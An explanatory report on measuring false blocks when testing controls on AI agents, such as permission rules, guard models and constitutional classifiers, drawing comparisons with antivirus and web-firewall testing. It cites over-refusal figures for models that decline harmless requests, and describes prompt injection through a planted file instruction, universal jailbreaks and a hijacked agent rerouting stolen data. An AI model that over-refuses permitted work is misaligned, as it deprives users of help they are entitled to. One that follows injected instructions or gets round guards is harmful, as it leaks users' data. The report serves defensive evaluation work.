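# Measuring false blocks in security tests of AI agents and software controls

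## What a security test of this kind measures

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands, send messages and call other programs for a user. Most deployments put some *control* between the agent and those tools, meaning any mechanism that decides whether a requested action may proceed. Examples include a permission gate in a coding tool, a policy engine, a web firewall, a second model that screens the first, and the first model's own refusals. The usual security test sends attacks to the control and counts how many succeed. A fuller test also sends legitimate requests and counts how many the control blocks, because a control that blocked everything would score perfectly on the attacks alone.

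### Three requests to one coding agent

Suppose a programmer is using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the agent attempts three things. First, it edits a source file, as the programmer asked. Second, it starts a deployment to the production servers, which the team's rules permit once a colleague has signed off. Third, it reads a file where an outsider has planted an instruction to post the project's `.env` file (which often holds passwords and access keys) to a web address, and it tries to comply.

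The third request, an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, results from *prompt injection*, in which text planted in a file, a web page or a tool's output diverts the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) explain in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* that agents are vulnerable because a language model cannot separate instructions from data by their syntax. Any channel that supplies text to the model can therefore carry an attack.

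A control can allow each of these requests, refuse it, or hold it and ask a person. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a type of rule for each outcome, called allow, deny, and ask. An ask rule shows the person the command and asks whether to proceed. The details of "ask" differ between systems. In *DelegationBench*, a 2026 benchmark of when agents should ask before acting, the person may approve, deny, or approve with a change. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that denies a request if nobody answers within a fixed time.

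In the example, the right answers are to allow the edit, ask about the deployment and refuse the upload. Claude Code's auto mode is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and it comes close to giving these answers. It allows edits inside the project without a further check and sends most riskier actions to a classifier, whose default block rules cover both production deployments and sending internal data outside. A team that wants to approve deployments can add an ask rule, which triggers a prompt even in auto mode.

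That classifier is a *guard model*, which is a model that judges another model's inputs, outputs or proposed actions. Some guard models, such as Llama Guard, classify chat text as safe or unsafe, while others inspect each tool call before it runs. Anthropic's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so it never sees the planted line in the file. It can still stop the upload, because the user didn't ask for one.

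### Refusals by the model and denials from outside it

The file edit may fail to happen because the model wrote that it could not help and never called the editing tool, or because it called the tool and a permission rule stopped the call. The programmer sees a block either way, and both count as blocks when measuring how much a control hinders its users.

False blocks by a permission rule and by the model itself have different causes and different fixes. A permission rule acts on a tool call regardless of what the model intended. Anthropic's documentation states that instructions in a prompt affect what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. An administrator can correct a bad rule by editing a line, whereas a model that refuses too readily needs different instructions or more training.

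A single refusal figure can hide whether the model or a software control stopped the request. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes blocks by a provider's input classifier, refusals written by the model and blocks by a filter on the finished output. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5 and the model refused a further 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for almost three quarters of the apparent over-caution. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts written refusals and content-filter stops together, and identifies the written ones by matching phrases of apology or inability, a method it calls a heuristic. The combined count is adequate for measuring how often users got no answer, but is of little help in working out which component to fix.

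The two mechanisms can also enforce the same policy with different results. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared them with an agent that had neither policy nor guard, which carried out violating calls in 98.5% of the attack episodes and rejected no benign requests. When the agent was given the policy in its prompt and left to enforce it, violating calls ran in 14.77% of the attack episodes and 8.79% of the benign requests were rejected. When a trained external guard judged the calls of an agent that had not seen the policy, the figures were 8.22% and 7.48%.

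An agent can still complete a task after a denied call, so the number of blocked actions and the number of failed tasks are separate measurements. In the customer-service trials of *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), 52 of the 68 airline trials and 108 of the 131 retail trials with at least one denied call succeeded.

### What "in scope" means

Whether a request is benign depends on a written policy that says who may do what. An *in-scope benign request* is a legitimate request that this policy permits the requester to make. Shang and colleagues write a policy as a set of permitted tools, a set of permitted resources, and conditions on how the agent may use them. A call breaks the policy if it uses a tool or resource outside these sets or violates a condition. For example, if everyone in a department may use a transfer tool for up to $500, a $400 transfer is in scope,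 but a $600 transfer by the same person for the same honest purpose is not.

A well-intentioned request can still be out of scope. Many of the airline denials in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* were correct, even if they might have annoyed customers, because they stopped agents from cancelling reservations that were not eligible for cancellation.

*TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of attacks on tool-using agents, shows how much a false-block rate depends on which blocks count as errors. One defence, Policy-Guard, blocked at least one call in 307 of 1,242 benign episodes (24.7%), where an episode is one complete run of a task. Of the blocked calls, 52 were outside what the task authorized. Another 175 were authorized, and the guard allowed them once a required step, such as explicit confirmation, was complete. The remaining 147 were authorized but never approved, and they occurred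 in 101 episodes (8.1%). A second defence, Tool-Guard, blocked calls in 32 benign episodes, but none of those calls was authorized, so it made no errors by this standard.

The correct answer may also depend on the user's preferences. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, compared the same actions with and without a note on those preferences, choosing notes that changed the correct answer. A cautious user's note might require confirmation for a routine write, while a permissive user's note might approve in advance an action that would otherwise need confirmation. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as the guard, was right on 72.5% of these actions without the note and 56.5% with it.

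A test needs a policy that is separate from the control's own settings. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. A broad deny rule on Amazon's cloud commands therefore also blocks the command that lists stored files, even if a narrower allow rule names it. That block is correct according to the settings, but it is an error if the team's policy lets developers list files. A tester who treated the settings as the policy would never find a false block in a rule-based control, however badly the rules were written.

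### Three true classes and three outcomes

Once there is a policy, every test request has a right answer before the control processes it. Chen and colleagues sort agent actions into three classes according to that answer. Plain reads and small, contained writes should run without review. A payment with no amount, an order relayed second-hand, a file name that matches two files or a single irreversible step should go to a person. Leaking data, wiping audit records and stealing credentials should be refused whatever the user wants.

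Setting these classes against the three outcomes gives nine cells. The counts below are invented, for a test of 200 requests.

| Right answer under the policy | Control allows | Control asks | Control refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be allowed (100) | Correct pass: 88 | Unnecessary approval: 8 | False block: 4 |
| Should be asked about (20) | Missed approval: 3 | Correct referral: 15 | False block of an approvable request: 2 |
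| Should be refused (80) | Missed attack: 6 | Referred attack: 10 | Correct refusal: 64 |

The requests in the middle row are legitimate, and the policy permits them with sign-off, like the deployment. Refusing one outright takes the decision away from the person entitled to make it, so this too is a *false block*, meaning an in-scope benign request that the control refuses outright. The outcome of a *referred attack* is still undecided, because the harm depends on what the approver does.

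A test's scores can easily leave out one kind of error. Besides overall accuracy and related scores, Chen and colleagues report an over-ask rate (the share of should-run actions sent to a person), an under-ask rate (the share of should-ask actions that ran) and refuse-recall (the share of should-refuse actions refused). A guard that refused every action would get perfect scores of 0%, 0% and 100%, because none of the three measures counts refusals of harmless actions. Only its accuracy, about 28% on their test set, would show the problem.

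### The basic rates

Four fractions summarize most of the table. For the invented test, we assume that five of the six missed attacks caused harm, and that the approver allowed one of the ten referred attacks, which also caused harm.

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator | Invented test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attacks whose harmful effect occurs | All attack attempts | 6/80 = 7.5% |
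| False block rate | In-scope benign requests refused outright | All in-scope benign requests tested | 6/120 = 5% |
| Unnecessary approval rate | Requests sent to a person that should have run at once | All requests that should have run at once | 8/100 = 8% |
| Referral rate | All requests sent to a person | All traffic, benign and hostile | 33/200 = 16.5% |

Whether an attack succeeds depends on its effect, and a request that gets past a control may have none. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* includes five attacks that disguise a command's name so thoroughly that PowerShell, the Windows command shell, rejects it as unknown. The paper's headline figures exclude these five attacks.

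Here, an attempt means any attack the tester launches, whether or not the agent acts on it. In *RUNTIMETICKETS*, Gao, Liu and He (2026) ran malicious add-on packages on working agents and counted how often a planted instruction got data out. With a fixed list of permitted destinations as the control, data got out in 15.8% of all attack runs, but in 75.0% of the runs where the agent tried to send it. The lower figure includes runs where the agent never tried to send the data, so the control had nothing to block. The rate among attacks the agent acted on is therefore a better measure of the control and should be reported separately.

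The false block rate and the unnecessary approval rate should be reported together, because a control can lower one by raising the other. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) reports no wrongful denials at any strictness setting. Stricter settings moved requests from "approved" to "escalated" without denying them, so only the count of escalations reflects the extra caution. A study that reports only "allow" and "block" has to count each "ask" as one or the other, and that choice alone can change its error rates substantially.

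Of the four, only the referral rate depends directly on the mix of traffic. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested a layered defence called CASCADE on 5,000 texts, about 70% of which were malicious. One configuration referred 68.5% of the texts to a person. By their counts, it referred 94% of the malicious texts and roughly 10% of the benign ones. If only one request in a hundred were malicious, the same configuration would refer about 11% of requests at those rates, which is still a heavy load for a human reviewer.

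### Other names for a false block

The literature has no settled word for this error. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) uses *over-refusal* for a model that declines a benign task, even when the task involves sensitive text. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) uses *over-defense* for prompt-injection detectors that flag harmless inputs. Gao and colleagues call it *overkill*, Shang and colleagues call it *over-block*, and *Agent Control Protocol* calls it a *false denial*. Anthropic's engineers use *false positive* for a benign action that the classifier blocks. This report uses *false block*.

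These terms overlap in meaning but are not interchangeable. An over-defense figure may include inputs that a detector only flagged, and the overkill rate counts whole runs, while other measures count single calls. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) uses *false deny* for cases where an approver, which is another model in its tests, rejects a benign request after the control has sent it for approval. This error is the approver's, so it needs to be counted separately from the control's false blocks.

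## Why scoring attacks alone favours the strictest control

A test that reports only attack success rewards a control for every refusal and never charges it for a wrong one.

### The nested-controls argument

Suppose two controls, A and B, are tested on the same fixed list of hostile and benign requests, and B refuses every request that A refuses, plus some others. B then stops every attack that A stops, so its attack success rate cannot be higher than A's. B also blocks every benign request that A blocks, so its false block rate cannot be lower. A ranking by attack success therefore never puts A ahead of B, and the two tie only when none of B's extra refusals stops an attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

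In the invented test of 200 requests above, the control had an attack success rate of 7.5% and a false block rate of 5%. Suppose the team adds a rule that refuses every command that uses the network. The rule stops two more attacks and blocks 30 more benign requests. Attack success falls to 5% and the false block rate rises to 30%, but a report on attacks alone would show only the improvement.

Adding blocking rules indefinitely leads to a control that refuses everything, with 0% attack success and 100% false blocks. No control can score better on attacks. In *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, a two-layer defence also reduced attack success to 0%. That score alone does not distinguish it from a control that refuses everything, but on a separate suite of ordinary tasks its block rate was 0.11% and its review rate was 0.89%. Some published defences are much closer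 to refusing everything. In *MirrorGuard* (2026), which tested computer-use agents, one defence wrongly blocked 84.62% of the benign tasks.

In most pairs of controls, each refuses something the other allows, but scoring attacks alone can still favour the one that blocks more legitimate requests. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) compares several configurations of a guard for agents in production. One combined an allowlist with a blocklist and wrongly approved 20 messages and wrongly blocked 82. Another used an allowlist refined over several rounds and wrongly approved 47 and wrongly blocked 36. A count of missed attacks would favour the first, though it made more than twice as many false blocks. A blocklist alone wrongly approved 488 messages and wrongly blocked 87, so blocking more legitimate requests doesn't by itself make a control safer.

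### When a refusal changes what happens next

The argument depends on the list of requests staying the same whatever the control decides. But a working agent reacts to refusals, so a control that refuses more can do worse. Suppose a hijacked agent tries to email a stolen file to an address that does not exist. Control A allows the email, which bounces, and the attack fails. Control B refuses the email, so the agent uploads the file to a website that both controls permit, and the attack succeeds.

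Some controls, such as the one described in *Agent Control Protocol*, also raise the risk score of later requests after earlier denials. An extra refusal early in a session can therefore affect requests that the new rule doesn't cover. The paper found no wrongful denials, even with three earlier denials on record. Still, a tester comparing such controls needs to run whole sessions, because testing requests in isolation would miss the effect.

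Controls that use a language model can give different results by chance, because the model may classify the same request differently on two runs. A stricter setting may therefore allow a request that the looser one blocked.

### One guard under two blocking rules

A tester can remove these complications by recording an agent's tool calls once and having every control judge the same recording. Shang and colleagues did this in AgentPolicyForge, fixing the requests, the visible state and the order of the calls. The main test set has 535 attack episodes and 535 benign ones. An attack succeeds if a forbidden call runs before the control's first block, and a benign episode counts as over-blocked if the control blocks any call in it.

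The guard assigns each call a level: 0 to pass it, 1 to monitor, 2 to verify, 3 to modify and 4 to block. In the main results, only Level 4 stops a call. Shang and colleagues then rescored the saved answers as if every level from 2 upwards stopped the call. This stricter rule blocks every call that the looser one blocks, plus those at Levels 2 and 3.

| Guard | Levels that block | Attack success | Benign over-block |
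|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 only | 19.63% | 3.55% |
| Before training | 2 and above | 3.18% | 14.58% |
| Trained, fixed archive | 4 only | 10.84% | 6.73% |
| Trained, fixed archive | 2 and above | 2.80% | 12.52% |
| Trained, growing archive | 4 only | 8.22% | 7.48% |
| Trained, growing archive | 2 and above | 2.99% | 12.52% |

The stricter rule made the untrained guard stop 88 more attacks, but also block 59 more benign episodes. When all three guards use the strict rule, both trained guards beat the untrained one on attacks and on over-blocking. But scoring attacks alone makes the untrained guard under the strict rule (3.18%) look better than either trained guard under the normal rule (10.84% and 8.22%), so changing the threshold would seem to have achieved more than ten rounds of training.

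How the two trained guards compare also depends on the blocking rule. Both learned from attacks built on an archive of strategies, which stayed at 18 for one guard and grew to 25 for the other. When only Level 4 blocks, the guard with the growing archive lets through 44 attacks and the other lets through 58. When Level 2 also blocks, the counts are 16 and 15. A difference of one attack is effectively a tie, so the stricter rule mostly removes the growing archive's advantage.

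In the saved answers, the guard with the growing archive stopped 15 attacks that the other guard missed, but the other guard had flagged 13 of them by answering "verify". The extra strategies mainly led the guard to block calls that it would otherwise have flagged. A tester who saw only each guard's attack success rate could not tell this from better detection.

The 14.58% is not a forecast for a deployed system, because carrying out the "verify" step might release many of the flagged calls. Shang and colleagues did not test that step.

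### What maximum security gained in Parallax

The trade-off can be much worse than it was for the untrained guard. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) tested an agent control called Shield with 280 attacks and 50 legitimate actions. He sent the tool calls straight to Shield, as a fully hijacked agent would, so no model could refuse them first.

Shield first applies fixed rules. Actions that the rules don't settle usually go to a pattern matcher and a trained classifier, either of which can block. Doubtful cases then go to a language model, which receives the proposed action but not the conversation, and finally to a person. By default, seven types of action, including writing files, sending email and making web requests, skip the classifier and go to the language model. In the maximum-security setting, the classifier checks those too.

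The default setting blocked 277 of the 280 attacks and none of the 50 legitimate actions. Maximum security blocked all 280 attacks and 18 (36%) of the legitimate actions. The three attacks that only maximum security blocked were the deletion of a temporary file, a web request to a plausible-looking address and an `env` command, which lists a system's settings. In the default run, the language model had classified all three as acceptable.

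The classifier caused 14 of the 18 false blocks. It was trained to recognise prompt injections from examples of injected text, but here it was applied to the contents of file writes, deletions, emails and web requests. It labelled the 14 harmless actions as injections with a confidence of 1.00, so a higher confidence threshold would not have helped. Fokou proposes retraining the classifier on labelled agent actions.

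The other four false blocks came from the language model, on shell commands that follow the same path in both settings. Fokou attributes them to variation between runs. The two settings are therefore not strictly nested, and the extra strictness accounts for about 14 of the 18 false blocks. Variation between runs may also explain one of the three additional attacks blocked, an `env` command. If that command followed the same path as other shell commands, the stricter setting did not change how Shield checked it.

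The attack results also come from a run made after Fokou had fixed gaps found in early tests, such as rules that left password files unprotected. He gives the 36% in the body of the paper, but the abstract reports that maximum security blocked 100% of attacks without mentioning the false blocks.

### The prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Anthropic faced the same problem with a chat model. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to provide information it should withhold, and a *universal* jailbreak works on most questions in a field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers, one for the user's prompts and one for the model's replies. They trained the classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

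About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted showed all ten answered with even half the detail an unrestricted model gave.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement, acknowledged that the system refused too many harmless queries and "might not be practical to deploy". Most of those refusals were probably unnecessary, but the 44% is not a false block rate, because it is a share of all traffic, which nobody had sorted into benign and hostile. An improved version with the same list of permitted and forbidden content refused about 1.74% of traffic, and fewer of the recorded attacks succeeded against it. Sharma and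 colleagues caution that the comparison of attacks may favour the improved version, because the attackers had targeted the prototype.

The researchers also built a version for chemical weapons only. It cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so an average over all traffic understates the effect on chemists.

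*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of the earlier design with three newer ones. It measured security by the number of serious vulnerabilities attackers found per thousand queries.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and reply together | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
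| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final production system | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

All three newer systems did better than the earlier design on both measures. A control can therefore become more secure and less obstructive at the same time, but a score based only on attacks would show only the first improvement. Part of the improvement came from checking doubtful exchanges again. In the final system, a first check that uses little compute sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, so a false alarm at the first stage does not necessarily lead to a refusal.

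The final system had the lowest vulnerability rate but refused more traffic than the two systems above it in the table. Its security advantage is also uncertain because it rests on one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the two-stage system.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. That comparison uses the 2025 paper's figure of 0.38 percentage points, which is an increase over an unguarded model. The drop is about 32% when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for the earlier design.

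### When false blocks seem cheap

A tester might accept all of this and still count only attacks, arguing that false blocks matter little in a rarely used system where one successful attack would be disastrous. Fokou makes a related case for maximum security in high-security environments whose operators will accept more false blocks in return for full coverage.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's internal activations, correctly notes that more harmless traffic means more false blocks at a fixed false-blocking rate. But a system that receives only ten legitimate requests a month would still block three or four of them at Parallax's 36% rate. In a high-consequence system, those requests may be high-consequence too. Blocking them might be tolerable if they were for routine reports, but not if they were for emergency shutdowns.

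Testers also need the false block rate to decide whether the trade is worthwhile. By Fokou's totals, maximum security stops about one more attack in every hundred and blocks 36 more legitimate requests in every hundred. If attacks and legitimate requests were equally common, the stricter setting would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did at least 34 times as much harm as a false block. With a hundred legitimate requests for every attack, it would have to do about 3,400 times as much harm. Some systems would meet that condition, but a tester who measured only attacks could not tell which.

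### When the test is only a bound on harm

An attack test can also have the narrower purpose of showing that harm stays below some limit. The prototype's 3,000 hours of attacks are useful evidence for this, and gathering it doesn't require benign requests.

However, such a limit applies only to the version that participants attacked. That version refused 44% of traffic, so their failure does not establish the same limit for the version that refused 1.74%. Anthropic later ran a public test with eight questions about chemical weapons. In an estimated 3,700 hours of attacks, one participant found a universal jailbreak. The questions and rules differed from those of the first test, so comparing the two results doesn't measure how relaxing the classifiers affected security. The results still show why a developer should test the version it intends to release.

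Meeting a limit on harm also can't justify choosing one control over another, since a control that refuses everything would meet any limit. Reporting the false block rate at the same setting shows whether people could use the control that met the limit.

### Testing only benign requests

The opposite mistake is to send only legitimate requests and count the refusals, because a control that allows everything then gets a perfect score. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, running every command without a check produced no false denials and an attack success rate of 98.3%. A test using only legitimate requests would give the same score to a gate that matched commands against text strings, which also produced no false denials but cut the attack success rate to 43.6%.

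Testing with both harmful and benign requests solves the problem only if the benign ones resemble real use. In *The Entanglement Wall*, a low false block rate on one set of harmless prompts did not carry over to legitimate requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. Many agent benchmarks include benign tasks, but they report the task completion rate, which is only a partial substitute for the false block rate. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), the completion rate closely tracked the false positive rate, but easy tasks may never trigger the refusals that users would meet.

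*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found this weakness in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of prompt injection. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, so a defence that holds the agent to its first plan can stop injections and still let it complete most of the tasks. The common benchmarks also contain few helpful instructions from third parties, such as a login prompt on a checkout page, so ignoring every outside instruction lowers a defence's score only slightly.

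Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that need both replanning and outside instructions, and paired them with attacks to make 560 test cases. Several defences that stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with almost no lost work did much worse on these tasks. Agents using defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of them. Two filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, were poor at distinguishing helpful instructions from malicious ones, and task completion fell almost to zero.

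## How antivirus and web-firewall testers count false alarms

Antivirus testers have counted both missed attacks and false blocks for years. They run harmless files alongside malware (hostile software) and mark a product down for blocking the harmless ones, an error they call a *false alarm* or *false positive*. Some web-firewall testers do the same with recorded web traffic.

### Choosing the clean files and sites

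AV-Comparatives, a testing laboratory, runs two main kinds of test on consumer antivirus products. One opens malicious web addresses on a computer protected by the product, and the other runs malicious files already on the computer.

For the web test, AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology* describes a clean set of websites and applications. Testers visit about 1,000 popular domains, chosen at random. They also install about 100 applications that ten download portals list as top, new or recommended. They download each application from its developer's site and record a block at any stage. Some products mainly filter web addresses and others mainly inspect files, so testing only sites or only files could unfairly penalise one kind of product.

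For the file test, the laboratory collects its own clean files. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has a complete collection of legitimate software, so the counts are useful mainly for comparing products. The testers count several false alarms in one application as one, and they leave out files that nobody uses any more and tools for evading software licences. A few vendors sometimes dispute the results, arguing that a program is too new, has few users or exists only in Chinese. AV-Comparatives rejects many of these arguments because applying them consistently would mean counting almost all clean software as malware at some point.

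Another laboratory, AV-TEST, excludes remote administration software, password recovery programs and commercial keyloggers so that every false alarm it counts is unambiguous, according to its *Test Modules under Windows*. But these are some of the hardest programs to judge. SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Home Anti-Malware* (2026) describes attackers who persuade victims to install a legitimate remote-management tool, and notes that blocking every such tool would make normal work impossible. A clean set without these programs probably understates the false alarms that a system administrator would see.

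### How false alarms lower an AV-Comparatives award

AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2025) ran 9,995 malware samples against 19 products. The testers sorted the products into groups by protection rate, then used the number of each product's false alarms to set its award. The award levels, from best to worst, are Advanced+, Advanced, Standard and Tested.

| False alarms | Group 1 (best protection) | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
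|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Advanced+ | Advanced | Standard | Tested |
| 11–20 | Advanced | Standard | Tested | Tested |
| 21–40 | Standard | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Over 40 | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |

Malwarebytes Premium blocked 9,983 samples, a protection rate of 99.88%, which put it in group 2. It would have earned an Advanced rating with ten or fewer false alarms, but it had 28, so it was rated Tested, two levels lower.

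The penalty for false alarms can outweigh a clear difference in protection. McAfee stopped every sample but had 46 false alarms and received the lowest award. Trend Micro missed 48 samples, had six false alarms and received Standard. AV-Comparatives still lowers the awards of products with high false-alarm rates, as it did in its *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026).

The September 2025 report gives the number of false alarms but not the number of clean files. A reader can rank the products but can't calculate a false block rate.

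The lists of individual false alarms can help anyone who adds extra checks to an existing control. Bitdefender, G Data and VIPRE all use Bitdefender's detection engine. Bitdefender's own product had seven false alarms and missed one sample. G Data had the same seven plus three from a second engine, and missed none. VIPRE had the same seven plus ten others, and missed two. A difference of one or two samples in 9,995 is negligible, so VIPRE's ten extra false alarms came with no visible gain in protection.

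### Half credit for asking the user

Some antivirus products ask the user whether a program may run. AV-Comparatives' testers always choose "Allow". If the product still stops the malware, it gets full credit. If the malware compromises the system, the testers class the case as "user-dependent" and give half credit.

Suppose a product blocks 940 of 1,000 samples, misses 20, and asks the user about 40 that go on to infect the computer. Its protection rate is 94% plus half of 4%, or 96%. This is equivalent to assuming that users would reject half of the malware they are asked about. A product that asked about every sample and stopped nothing itself would score 50%.

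The September 2025 results don't show whether half is the right fraction, because no product left any case to the user. The formula also applies only to malware. AV-Comparatives' published rules include no matching half penalty for a needless question about a clean program, which is the error that SE Labs grades in the most detail.

### How SE Labs scores a prompt and a wrong block

SE Labs tests each product with 100 attacks and 100 legitimate programs and websites. In these tests, products rarely label a legitimate program as malware. More often they label it "unknown" or "suspicious", or make the user decide. SE Labs therefore gives each response an interaction score based on both the label, which is one of six, and the action.

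| Product's label | Allows silently | Asks, recommends allowing | Asks, no recommendation | Asks, recommends blocking | Blocks silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Not classified | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Suspicious | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

SE Labs gives a product 2 points for silently allowing a legitimate program and −2 for silently blocking it as malicious. It then multiplies this interaction score by a number from 1 to 5, depending on how widely people use the program. Allowing one of the most popular programs therefore scores 10 and blocking it scores −10, a difference of 20 points. For one of the least used programs, the difference is 4 points.

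In the April–June 2026 test, Malwarebytes Premium silently allowed 97 of the legitimate items and blocked three. It scored 628 of a possible 680 points, or 92%. SE Labs doesn't itemise the 52 lost points, but they would fit one block in the top popularity category (20 points) and two in the next (16 each), all labelled malicious. The report's table of categories has no items in the top category and implies a maximum of 640 rather than 680, so it is probably wrong. The equivalent table in SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Home Anti-Malware* (2025) does add up to the stated maximum.

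Malwarebytes also stopped 99 of the 100 attacks, for 391 of 400 protection points. It made three wrong blocks, and its total was 1,019 of 1,080, or 94%, which earned it an AA award. McAfee had the same 391 protection points but no wrong blocks, and that difference alone gave it 99% and the higher AAA award.

This total depends heavily on the weights. Malwarebytes lost nine points for the one attack that got past it, while Webroot lost 20 for its single wrong block. SE Labs deducted more than twice as much for blocking one legitimate item as for letting one attack compromise the computer. Scanguard failed to stop six attacks but made no wrong blocks, and it received AAA, a higher award than Malwarebytes received. SE Labs has acknowledged this effect in a notice in *All Press Releases*, which attributes an earlier 93% total for Scanguard entirely to its perfect score on legitimate software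 and calls its 81% protection rating "very poor". SE Labs describes the weights for attacks as its own opinion and publishes the counts so that readers can apply different weights.

### Whether popular programs should count for more

AV-Comparatives also estimates how many people use each wrongly flagged program, but it publishes the estimate for information only, because a faulty detection rule that flags a rare program today may flag a common one tomorrow. Vendors also tend to fix errors on very popular programs quickly, so a test on any given day rarely finds such an error. SE Labs argues for weighting false alarms by a program's popularity because blocking Microsoft Word disrupts far more people than blocking an obsolete browser toolbar.

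A weighted score estimates disruption to current users better than a plain count does, but a plain count is better for spotting carelessly written detection rules. The two can differ widely. McAfee had 46 false alarms in AV-Comparatives' September 2025 test, but handled all 100 legitimate items correctly in SE Labs' test of June to August that year. The versions tested differed slightly, but the difference in clean sets is the more likely explanation. Many of AV-Comparatives' false alarms involved obscure packages, with names like Kgdmnprn and Vbhxhsigning, and a set of 100 items is unlikely to include such software.

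### Replaying a million legitimate web requests

A *web application firewall* (WAF) inspects the requests that browsers send to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. open-appsec's *Best WAF Solutions in 2026* compares about a dozen firewall configurations in a test from December 2025. Check Point, the security company that makes the open-appsec firewall, ran the test, and its own product came first for the third year in a row.

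The testers recorded 1,040,242 legitimate requests while signing up, searching, filling shopping carts and uploading files on 692 real websites. They replayed these through each firewall along with 74,284 attack payloads, most of them from a public collection assembled by a German security firm. They tested the firewalls without tuning, although administrators normally add exceptions after installation. Three products ran in two configurations.

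| Firewall and configuration | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| NGINX App Protect, default | 91.009% | 2.868% |
| NGINX App Protect, strict | 97.907% | 25.4% |
| open-appsec, blocks only at "critical" confidence | 99.47% | 0.563% |
| open-appsec, default (blocks at "high" and above) | 99.56% | 0.994% |
| AWS, Amazon's rules | 79.891% | 6.046% |
| AWS, Amazon's rules plus F5's | 80.445% | 6.133% |

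In each pair, the configuration that blocked more attacks also blocked more legitimate requests, but at very different rates of exchange. NGINX's strict policy stopped about 5,100 more attacks and blocked about 234,000 more legitimate requests. The additional F5 rules on AWS stopped about 410 more attacks and blocked about 900 more legitimate requests. (The second AWS configuration adds another company's rules and isn't a stricter setting of the same ones.)

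open-appsec ranks the products by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of attacks blocked and the share of legitimate requests allowed. A firewall that refuses everything gets 50%, as does one that allows everything, so neither extreme wins. NGINX falls from 94.1% on its default policy to 86.3% on the strict one. But the average can still make an unusable product look passable. Microsoft's Azure firewall scored 71.6% although it blocked 54.4% of the legitimate requests. The average also gives one percentage point of attacks the same value as one percentage point of legitimate traffic, which suits few websites, because attacks are usually a small part of what they receive.

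The legitimate requests also revealed a problem that a test using only attacks would have missed. Open-appsec says that soon after testing began, a firewall from its competitor Imperva started redirecting every request to a non-existent address whose name referred to the test. Because the legitimate requests failed too, open-appsec disqualified the result and reported Imperva's figures from the previous year.

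Some firewalls also block requests they can't inspect fully. Many firewalls inspect only the first part of a request, often 8 to 128 kilobytes, so an attacker can start with filler and hide a payload beyond that limit. Azure, AWS and Barracuda blocked oversized requests by default, which stops the attack but also blocks legitimate large uploads.

open-appsec's *Web Application Firewall (WAF) Comparison Project* makes the datasets and tools public, so a competitor can rerun the test and check the figures. That is a real safeguard against misreported results. It is a weaker one against a favourable choice of test requests, since the company that chose them also trains the winning firewall, and any vendor can tune its product to a public dataset.

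### What carries over to AI agents

Replaying recorded use is the easiest method for agent testers to borrow. A company that already runs an agent can replay requests from its own logs, as open-appsec replayed browsing sessions. AV-Comparatives checks sites and programs separately, and agent testers can do the same for model refusals and permission rules. The model may refuse a harmless question before it ever reaches a permission rule, so the set of harmless requests needs to test both.

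Weighting by use can change the result greatly. Suppose a tester tries 50 kinds of request, once each, and the control wrongly blocks two: running the project's tests, which makes up 20% of real requests, and renewing a security certificate, which makes up 0.1%. The plain false block rate is 4%, and the weighted rate is 20.1%. The tester should report both, because a rare request can still be urgent.

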